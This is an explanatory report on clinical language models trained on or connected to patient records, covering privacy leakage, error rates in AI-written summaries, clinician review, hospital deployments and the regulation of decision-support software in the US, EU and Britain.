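Developers can also restrict who gets the model. Lehman and Johnson released their Clinical-T5 weights only through PhysioNet, under the same conditions as the MIMIC notes. They cited evidence that the largest version of GPT-2, an early general-purpose decoder, had memorised sensitive text, while the smallest had leaked very little. Their models include a decoder, which they thought made leakage more likely, and they wrote that the models "should not be distributed".

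Lu, Dou and Nguyen posted their ClinicalT5, also trained on MIMIC-III, on the public website Hugging Face. The model's page includes code for loading it and a request for citation, but no privacy warning or conditions of access.

The open model may well be the safer of the two. It was trained on notes very briefly, probably for less than one pass through them, while Lehman's team used the same notes about 20 times. Both models also learned from de-identified notes. These are reasons to expect little leakage, but a proper audit would be better evidence.

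Restricting the weights does little to hinder research in this case. Anyone who meets PhysioNet's conditions can also apply to read the MIMIC notes, and the weights are unlikely to reveal anything that the notes don't. The rule excludes people who have not agreed to protect the data, as intended. Restricting a model trained on a hospital's private notes hinders research more, because outsiders can't check the developers' claims without access to the model.

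Membership tests can work from a model's predictions alone, so keeping the weights private doesn't remove the risk if anyone can still query the model. A hospital needs to control who can use the model as well as who can download it. It should also audit the model before any public release, because it can't recall weights that other people have copied.

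## How often do models misstate what a patient's record says?

A model can misstate a patient's record even if it reveals nothing about the records it was trained on. Published error rates range from about 3% of answers to about two-thirds of summaries, partly because researchers count different things. Most of the recent evidence is about general-purpose models, and the few studies of text written by models trained on patients' records are small.

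### Four kinds of error

The table shows four ways in which a summary could misstate the stay of the invented heart failure patient.

| Error | In the summary | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "She went home with oxygen." | No mention of oxygen |
| Omission | No mention of follow-up | Cardiology appointment in two weeks |
| Fact from the wrong date | "Creatinine at discharge was 1.9 mg/dL." | 1.9 on day 1, 1.2 on day 5 |
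| Correct fact, wrong weight | Opens with her kidney injury and leaves heart failure to the last line | Heart failure was the main problem; the kidney injury improved |

A wrong creatinine value could lead a patient's family doctor to think her kidneys had not recovered and cut the dose of a drug she needs. Errors of emphasis are the hardest to count, because every sentence is true and doctors may disagree about which facts should come first.

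Invented facts are often plausible. In one summary described in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model wrote that doctors had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because of "worsening control". They had actually raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Other errors come from misread abbreviations. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a tool tested on Kenyan primary care notes expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

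A summary can read well but be of little use because of what it omits. In a case from *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a rehabilitation clinician received an AI-written discharge summary that listed a patient's new drugs, including one for seizures. The summary did not explain the dose or mention whether the patient had had a seizure.

### Why the unit matters

If each claim in a summary has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the share of summaries with at least one error is:

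1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a model's claims are wrong and errors are independent, a summary with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). With 60 claims, the chance is 45%. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a tool that makes errors in about a quarter of its 30-claim summaries.

The formula can also estimate the error rate per claim from the error rate per summary. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Invented information appeared in 42% of the summaries, 47% omitted something relevant, and only 33% had no errors. If each summary made 30 independent claims, an invention rate of 1.8% per claim would produce the 42% figure.

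Errors may cluster, for example in the summaries of patients with confusing records. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of 30 claims each, and makes ten errors in each of three summaries and none in the rest. The error rate per claim is 1%, but only 3% of the summaries contain errors. Researchers therefore need to report both rates.

Studies also need to report how severe the errors are. In the San Francisco study, the average error scored 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three errors could have caused permanent harm or worse.

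### Models trained on patients' records

In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (2023), the developers of GatorTronGPT tested whether physicians could tell its text from doctors' writing. They took 30 passages from University of Florida notes, gave the model the first 15 tokens of each and had it generate the rest. Two physicians then rated these passages and 30 real ones without knowing the source of each. They gave the model's text an average of 7.00 out of 9 for clinical relevance and consistency, against 6.97 for the doctors' text, and identified the author correctly only 49% of the time. The physicians also found that the model's text generally lacked clinical logic.

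This test showed that the model could imitate a note but did not measure accuracy. Fifteen tokens contain very little information about a patient, so the model had to make up nearly everything that followed and had no record to misstate.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at a hospital in Seoul. They trained it further, mainly on medical knowledge, and fine-tuned it on 592 emergency discharges. The model then drafted discharge notes for 50 other patients from their records. Six drafts omitted something, and one described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received.

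The omissions were probably minor, because six physicians who wrote their own notes on the same patients left out the same items 58% of the time. The rate of invented information is very uncertain, because one case in 50 drafts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 11%.

Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries can also make a model less accurate. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), this fine-tuning made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's text more fluent but nearly doubled the number of invented facts, to 57. When the researchers instead guided the model with an automatic error detector, the count fell to 22.

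*Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) suggests a likely reason. Doctors often decide on follow-up and instructions for the patient while writing the discharge summary, so these details are not in the earlier notes. A model trained to reproduce such summaries from the notes is rewarded for adding facts that the notes don't contain. Developers could reduce this problem by removing unsupported sentences from the summaries before training.

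### Questions about 183 Finnish patients

Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested 14 open-weight models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The models received each patient's whole record extract and answered questions such as which breast had the tumour. An oncologist had already written the correct answers.

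The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly according to an automatic grader. An oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers that the grader had marked wrong.

| Oncologist's judgement | Answers | Share of all 1,664 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong, but not clinically significant | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong and clinically significant | 48 | 2.9% |

The study averaged about nine questions per patient. If errors were independent, a doctor who asked nine questions about one patient would get at least one clinically significant error about 23% of the time.

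For 16 questions, the model answered one wording correctly but made a clinically significant error on another wording with the same meaning. Questions about timing were among the hardest. The models' accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery.

Error rates in ordinary use could well be higher. The prompts listed the possible answers, and the extracts contained only information relevant to breast cancer. The oncologist did not review answers that the grader marked correct, so any errors among them went uncounted. The researchers also dropped questions that the oncologist answered differently on a second attempt two months later. These made up 12.6% of the questions answered twice, which suggests that records are often ambiguous even to a specialist.

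A hospital that compresses a model to fit its computers also has to retest it. Storing Llama's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered its accuracy to 92.1%, but storing them in 8 bits lowered it to 65.1%. The effect varied greatly between models.

The medically trained MedGemma-27B scored 92.1%, no better than the general model of the same size and family, which scored 92.7%. None of the models was known to have been trained on a large collection of hospital notes, so the study doesn't show whether such training would reduce errors.

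### The Mount Sinai summaries

In August 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a preprint about a summary tool built into Epic's record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the study, which covered 706 summaries of 445 patient encounters. The researchers split each summary into single factual claims and built an automatic detector for hallucinated ones. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries.

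The 12% is a share of claims, not of summaries. The average summary had about 60 claims, of which the detector flagged seven. The flagged claims may not all be errors, though Yesil Science calls them fabricated. In a check of five summaries, physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of claims. If the other 3% were all false alarms, the true rate would be about 9%, and if they were all missed errors, it would be about 15%. Five summaries are too few to be confident even of that range. Yesil Science gives no breakdown by severity, so many of the flagged claims could be trivial.

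The tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes, which creates an obvious risk of omissions. But hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so this percentage doesn't measure how many important facts were missing. When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. Some differences may be harmless changes in what the tool included, but a doctor who has checked one version can't assume the next is also correct.

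### Safety reminders

Another study led by Mount Sinai tested whether models follow unsafe instructions. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that researchers gave 20 open-weight models 601 prepared cases, 100 of them derived from MIMIC-IV, and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Adding a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else cut the share of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

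A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so the result is useful, but one choice in ten was still potentially harmful. The experiment also didn't measure how often models misstate a record. A model could report a patient's kidney function correctly and still follow an order for a dangerous dose. Other researchers had less success with safety instructions, which brought only limited and inconsistent improvements in a test of 16 models described in UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026).

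### How accurate are doctors?

Doctors also make mistakes when they summarise records. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries. At Imperial College London, 12 doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing who had written them. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

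These results are a good reason not to require a model to be perfect. But a reader's approval of a summary is weaker evidence of its accuracy than a check of each claim against the record, because readers can miss a plausible error in a fluent summary.

### Source links and automatic fact-checking

Some tools link each sentence they write to the note or test result it came from. A doctor could then see within seconds that a creatinine of 1.9 dates from the first day. The link helps only if the doctor opens it, and facts the tool leaves out have no link.

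Automatic fact-checking splits a summary into claims, searches the record for relevant passages and asks a second model whether those passages support each claim. This method is suited to detecting invented facts, and it can catch wrong dates if the search returns dated entries. It is much less suited to detecting omissions, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found with notes based on consultation transcripts.

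Researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and asked language models to score them. When the error was an added or altered fact, eight versions of this check gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs. When the error was an omission, the figure was 50 to 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The checks improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods detected 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. If 300 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would miss 189 of them and wrongly flag 43 of the 700 complete notes. Listing every important fact would probably be harder for a long hospital chart than for one conversation.

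Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors in these audits. A hospital that relied only on automatic fact-checking, which can miss omissions, could therefore report very few errors while missing most of them.

### What reviewing clinicians miss

Most hospitals rely on a clinician to correct the draft before signing it. The table shows how often reviewers dealt with known errors in three studies.

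*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial with real patients in a children's emergency department. Song and colleagues had six physicians edit their model's drafts in a simulated record system. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 drafted replies to patients' messages, and that four of the replies contained errors.

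| Study | Error in the draft | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Yesil's account of the children's trial | Unsupported additions | 18 of 22 |
| Yesil's account of the children's trial | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 6 of 22 |
| Song and colleagues | Splint and dressing never given | By 5 of 6 physicians |
| Biro and colleagues | Four errors in replies to patients | By 5 to 7 of 20 physicians for each error |

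In the Seoul study, only the least experienced physician left the invented splint in the note. In Biro's study, physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics.

In the children's trial, doctors removed most additions but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations. A wrong expansion is probably easier to miss because it replaces something that was in the record. Software could leave ambiguous abbreviations as the doctor typed them, at least in text meant for other clinicians. In this trial, however, assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records.

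If a draft again has 30 claims and a 1% error rate per claim, 26% of summaries contain an error before review. That share falls to about 5% if reviewers correct errors as often as reviewers in the children's trial removed additions, and to about 20% if they correct errors only as often as those reviewers fixed abbreviations.

Evidence conflicts on whether omissions are harder to spot than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, concludes that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A reviewer who has just examined the patient may notice a missing fact more easily than one who knows the patient only from the chart.

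Polished writing may also make reviewers less careful. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that residents there edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physicians' summaries, though senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. A low edit rate can therefore mean that the drafts were good or that nobody checked them closely. In the children's trial, doctors edited 48 of 58 drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations, so a high edit rate doesn't prove careful review either. To find out what reviewers miss, a hospital has to check a sample of both the original drafts and the signed versions against the record.

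## What happened when hospitals used these models?

Several hospitals have connected language models to live patient records. Their published results mostly cover the models' accuracy or their use by staff, and seldom cover what happened to patients.

### Ways to study a model in live use

The table lists the main kinds of study, roughly in order of how close they come to showing an effect on patients.

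| Kind of study | What the hospital does | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Runs the model on live records and hides the output | Whether the software gets its data in time and works reliably | Whether the predictions are right |
| Prospective test without action | Stores the predictions and waits for the outcomes | Accuracy on new patients | Whether acting on the predictions helps |
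| Use without a comparison group | Gives staff the output and logs what they do | Whether staff use the tool, and for what | Whether they would have done as well without it |
| Before-and-after study | Compares outcomes before and after the launch | Whether outcomes changed | Whether something else changed them |
| Randomised trial | Lets chance decide which patients, clinicians or wards get the model | Whether the model changed outcomes | Whether the same would happen elsewhere |

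A study lower in the table doesn't replace one higher up. For example, a hospital with a thousand regular users may know less about its model's error rate than a hospital that tested its model silently, without showing the output to clinicians.

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four wards in New York. For one group, software alerted the patients' nurses and doctors or a team of intensive care physicians when patients were getting worse. For the other group, it created the alerts but sent them to nobody. Researchers could use the unsent alerts to find patients in the comparison group who were equally ill by the model's measure. But they did not assign patients at random, so other differences in the groups' care could explain a difference in outcomes.

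### NYUTron's live test

NYU Langone ran NYUTron on its discharge notes from January to April 2022. Jiang and colleagues call this a single-arm, non-interventional trial, meaning every discharge received a prediction, there was no comparison group, and the study did not change anyone's care. The figures below marked "about" are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | Total |
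|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | about 10,400 | about 13,100 |
| Not flagged | 579 | about 15,600 | about 16,200 |
| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

As noted earlier, the AUROC was 0.787, with 82.3% recall and 20.6% precision. The model flagged roughly 110 discharges a day.

Six physicians then reviewed 100 randomly chosen readmissions that NYUTron had flagged. They judged that 61 were unplanned and that 27 had been preventable at the time of discharge. Fifty would have brought a financial penalty from Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people. In 12 of the 61 unplanned cases, the patient died or had another adverse event after returning, and the physicians thought half of these events were preventable.

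If 27% of all the flagged readmissions were preventable, the 13,100 flags included about 730 preventable readmissions, or one in 18. With a sample of only 100, the true figure could be between about one in 14 and one in 27. The physicians also knew that each patient had returned, and a mistake is easier to see in hindsight. They did not review the 579 readmissions that the model missed, so nobody knows how many of those were preventable.

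NYUTron gave planned readmissions an average risk of 82% and unplanned ones only 32%, perhaps because the discharge notes for planned readmissions mentioned the next admission. Staff don't need a warning about a return the hospital has already arranged, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would tend to keep these warnings and drop those for unplanned readmissions. A hospital could avoid this by excluding planned readmissions from the outcome the model is trained to predict.

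It is also unclear how often doctors would learn something new from a flag. In a separate test on 20 old discharge summaries, NYUTron identified nine of the 11 patients who returned to hospital, while the median physician identified about half. Both wrongly flagged one of the nine who did not return. The result is promising, but it rests on a difference of three or four patients. The physicians also had only the summaries, whereas a doctor discharging a patient has usually met them.

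The study did not measure effects on patients. Jiang and colleagues write that the "ultimate validation" must come from randomised trials of particular interventions. They suggest follow-up calls for low-risk patients and more care not to discharge high-risk patients too early, with physicians supervising the decisions.

In 2023 NVIDIA, a chip company that worked on the project, reported that NYUTron had processed more than 50,000 discharges and that NYU, after its silent testing, was emailing the model's predictions to physicians. Oermann's team was planning a clinical trial of interventions based on those predictions. A search found no published results from that trial.

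NYU Langone's publicity article *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care* states that the model "estimated 79 percent of patients' actual length of stay". This is almost certainly a misreading of the paper's AUROC of 0.787 for that task.

### A chart assistant in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, gave its staff a tool that answers questions about a patient's chart. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe the tool in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. They built it on Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model, so it tests connecting an existing model to the record rather than training one on notes.

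Clinicians open the assistant inside Epic. Software gives the model the patient's allergies, drugs and chronic conditions, each with the date staff recorded it. It then adds as many as 20 notes and reports, stopping at 50,000 characters, and can fetch the ten most recent suitable documents from other care providers through a regional network. Each answer comes with a list of the documents the model received. The hospital runs the model on its own server, which cost $400,000 and also handles other projects. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model would need hardware costing less than $50,000.

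| | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
| Users | 28 senior physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Questions per conversation | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Regular users | 18 every day | 561 at least once a week |

In the pilot, summaries and searches for particular facts each made up about 29% of conversations. Requests for possible diagnoses made up another 25%, and requests for help writing notes made up 15%. In one case the assistant suggested that tuberculosis, which the doctors had not considered, might be causing a patient's low oxygen level.

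These figures show that staff were willing to keep using the assistant after the novelty of the first month. But the 1,028 users averaged only about 15 conversations each over five months, and a minority of heavy users raised that average. Questions per conversation may have dropped because the first answer was usually good enough or because people gave up sooner, and there is no way to tell which from usage logs.

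The hospital learned little about the assistant's accuracy because physicians in the pilot rated only 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Omissions were the most common specific complaint, partly because the assistant could not retrieve some pathology results. One doctor reported that the assistant had invented a claim that the team was considering palliative care for a patient. The team was in fact considering it but had not yet written it down.

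Even the positive ratings are hard to interpret. One came with a comment that the assistant had described an eye operation incorrectly, naming the same muscle for both parts of a procedure that involved two different muscles. Ratings became even less frequent after the hospital-wide launch. Few complaints from busy clinicians are very weak evidence of a low error rate. Griot and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring in addition to user ratings.

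Griot and colleagues chose not to measure patient outcomes or time saved, because that would have required a controlled study. This was reasonable for a first deployment, but without those measurements, the study doesn't support their conclusion that such systems "can deliver consistent value". Staff can like a tool that saves them no time. The paper cites a trial in Epic in which automatically drafted replies to patients' messages did not measurably reduce workload.

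Saint-Luc would have been a good place to measure time savings, because its emergency physicians spend an average of 20 minutes per patient reviewing the available information before a consultation. The hospital could have given the assistant to a random half of them first, then compared the two groups' preparation times and the number of important facts each missed.

### ChatGPT and Curiosity

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a connection that lets clinicians ask questions about patients' charts through ChatGPT for Healthcare, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported in *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Clinicians can consult both the record and public medical sources without leaving ChatGPT. The Brussels team instead put its assistant inside the record system so that doctors would not have to switch between programs.

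In *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*, Bruce (2026) reports that Craig Kwiatkowski, the chief information officer of Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, and four other health system leaders shared a condition for accepting the integration. The figures from Brussels shouldn't reassure them much, because they come from an assistant that uses a different model and its own method of choosing documents. A hospital would learn more by having clinicians check ChatGPT's answers against a sample of its own charts before a wide launch.

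Epic's event model, Curiosity, is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, researchers at health systems that contribute to Cosmos got access to the first version in a virtual laboratory to test new uses, according to TechTarget. Epic says Curiosity "will undergo case-by-case evaluation" before it becomes part of daily work. This is sensible because the model can predict hundreds of different events, and good results for readmission don't show that its predictions of asthma attacks are safe to use.

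At its annual meeting in August 2026, Epic presented new tools for decisions at the point of care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The announcement is not evidence that doctors already use Curiosity to treat patients, or that using it helps.

Health systems could start by running a model on current patients without using its predictions in their care. Nagarathnam and colleagues report that the training data for Curiosity-0826-4B end on 16 April 2025, so a hospital that ran this test today would be testing the model on patients treated more than a year after that date. The hospital could also check how complete each record is when the model makes a prediction. TechTarget reports hopes that Curiosity will shorten the time to diagnosis and keep some patients out of the emergency department.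 Testing for these effects would require a study with a comparison group.

### A simpler score with a response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, has reported fewer deaths after introducing the Epic Deterioration Index, a conventional statistical model that is much simpler than a language model. According to The Hospitalist, the index uses ordinal logistic regression. It combines 31 items from the record, including vital signs, test results and nurses' assessments, into a risk score that it updates every 15 minutes.

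The group connected the score to its rapid response teams, critical care staff who visit patients on ordinary wards. When a patient's score passed 60, the software sent an alert straight to the team's mobile devices, so nobody had to notice the score on a screen first (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

Researchers compared high-risk patients before and after the change and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the main figures, which cover 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals.

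| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| High-risk stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers found that the odds of death fell by 18%. The unadjusted fall is larger:

1 − (0.186 ÷ 0.814) ÷ (0.231 ÷ 0.769) = 24%

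An 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, compared with 45 before adjustment. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared after adjustment, which suggests the later patients were somewhat less likely to die anyway.

That would still be a large benefit, but a before-and-after study can't show that the alerts caused it. Treatments, staffing and the mix of patients can change over the years of a project like this, and statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers measured.

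The way the study chose its patients could also affect the result, because the score determined who counted as high-risk. Suppose that 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the launch. Suppose also that nurses then checked patients more closely, and the extra measurements pushed another 331 people over the threshold, of whom only 5% died. The death rate would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% even though no one had been saved. There is no sign of this in either account of the study, and risk adjustment should correct for some of it.

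The extra rapid response calls are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more calls and three to five fewer deaths. For the calls alone to account for this, roughly one in every three or four would have had to save a life. Some teams may also have reached patients sooner than they otherwise would have. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness and alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

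Pennic's article goes further, claiming the study "proved" that the alerts drove the reduction, which the design can't support. RWJBarnabas could strengthen its case without a new trial by comparing patients who scored just above 60 with those who scored just below. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only the higher-scoring group triggers the automatic alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to the same score.

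The alerts can also make the score's predictions self-fulfilling, because the events it predicts include a rapid response call, according to The Hospitalist.

### What randomised trials have tested

Stronger evidence comes from a trial of another warning system, which applies machine learning to nurses' records as they write them. NEJM Journal Watch does not describe it as a language model. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use the warnings or continue as usual. Assigning whole units, called cluster randomisation, avoids asking the same nurses to use a warning for one patient and ignore it for the next.

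Across about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. If the groups were equal in size, there were about 165 deaths with the system and 285 without it. Stays were also shorter in the units with the system. The number of units also matters, because a few unusually good wards could influence the result, but random assignment makes this much less of a concern than at RWJBarnabas.

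A model based on nurses' records may partly detect what the nurses already suspect, but it can still help if it brings their concern to a doctor who would otherwise have acted later.

Language models have also been tested in randomised trials, but a trial of documents does not measure the effect on patients. In the children's emergency department trial discussed earlier, no final record contained a seriously consequential discrepancy. Only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, so the result is compatible with a serious error in as many as one in 20 such records.

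A readmission trial of a note-trained model would be practical for a large health system. Suppose NYU gave follow-up calls to a random half of the patients flagged by NYUTron, and the calls prevented one in ten of their readmissions. The readmission rate would fall from 20.6% to 18.54%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need:

patients per group = 7.84 × (0.206 × 0.794 + 0.1854 × 0.8146) ÷ (0.206 − 0.1854)² ≈ 5,800

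The trial would need 11,600 patients, fewer than the number of discharges NYUTron flagged in its four-month test, but nurses would have to call about 55 patients a day. The assumed effect is also optimistic, because if only 27% of flagged readmissions are preventable, the calls would have to prevent more than a third of those. If they prevented one in 20 of all readmissions instead, the trial would need about 47,000 patients and take more than 14 months.

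Kaiser Permanente has already run a randomised study of about this size with a conventional model. From May to December 2022, it assigned 9,959 patients at 19 Californian hospitals to usual care or to a programme with a medication review, help with booking appointments and weekly calls for 30 days. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* explains that Kaiser used the model to find lower-risk patients likely to benefit, instead of choosing those most likely to return. NYU could use the same approach to direct calls away from patients whose readmission is already planned.

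## Who checks a model before and after a hospital adopts it?

No general rule requires a hospital to run a trial like Kaiser's before it uses a language model. Regulators check software in advance only if it counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on what its developer intends it to do. Most of the remaining checks fall to the hospital.

### Four conditions in the United States

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed several kinds of software from the American definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), by two employees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists patient records, administrative software and some decision-support software among them. The FDA regulates medical devices, and decision-support software is exempt from that regulation only if it meets four conditions, which the agency's *Clinical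 Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with examples.

| Condition | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Avoid analysing medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Detecting an abnormal rhythm from a heart tracing |
| Information | Work from accepted medical information, such as test results or discharge summaries | A heart risk score that uses genetic variants of unproven relevance |
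| Advice | Support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | An insulin calculator for patients |
| Review | Let the professional check the basis for the advice | A sepsis alarm, which leaves too little time to check |

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. Critics had argued that the 2022 version added restrictions not found in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A tool that gives one specific answer still fails the advice condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant. The FDA still regulates tools that predict death in hospital from near-real-time measurements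 so that staff can step in immediately.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the changes would promote AI innovation, but the guidance barely mentions AI.

The review condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its advice. The FDA still treats it as a device because doctors can't see which parts of the record it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which facts most influenced the advice.

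### The label that vendors no longer have to provide

Hospitals have also been able to get information from vendors about the tools in their record systems. Since January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal office that certifies record software, has required vendors to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool, including who funded it, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed in tests. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask for them. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that the requirement covers tools that a vendor supplies as part of a certified product, so it never applied to a score that a hospital built for itself.

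This requirement ends on 28 December 2026. ONC's original proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and the AI disclosures. The final rule, published in October, cuts only 14 criteria, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). But it still drops the AI disclosures and the vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

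According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters argued that the disclosures' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software.

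The commenters have the better argument. The committee deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know which years its training data came from, even if a doctor on a night shift doesn't. Leaving safety to the FDA also leaves a gap, because many of these tools fall outside its device rules. The loss is limited, though, because vendors that want to avoid device regulation still have a reason to disclose a tool's inputs, training data and test results. The FDA recommends that developers describe these to meet its review condition. Hospitals can also demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.

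### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, software with a medical purpose must meet the medical device rules, whether or not it uses AI. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body before a company can sell it. The AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including medical devices that need such an assessment.

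Those extra duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for the high-risk duties as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include access to essential services.

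The two sets of rules overlap. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying them by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Until such a change becomes law, developers have to prepare for both.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. There is no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

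### Three cases

A readmission model that a hospital builds itself, such as NYUTron, works from a discharge note, which the FDA accepts as ordinary medical information. Nobody has to act on the score within minutes, so it resembles the long-term risk estimates that the FDA has said it will leave alone. But NYUTron returns only a probability, and a doctor can't tell which facts in the note produced it, so it would probably fail the review condition. The older LACE score passes easily because a doctor can recalculate it from four facts. The condition favours simpler models, even where they are less accurate.

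A small design change could also affect whether the FDA treats software as a device. The agency does so if the software uses daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar measurements to predict a heart failure patient's next hospital stay. If a hospital added home monitoring to its readmission score, the score would be much more like that example.

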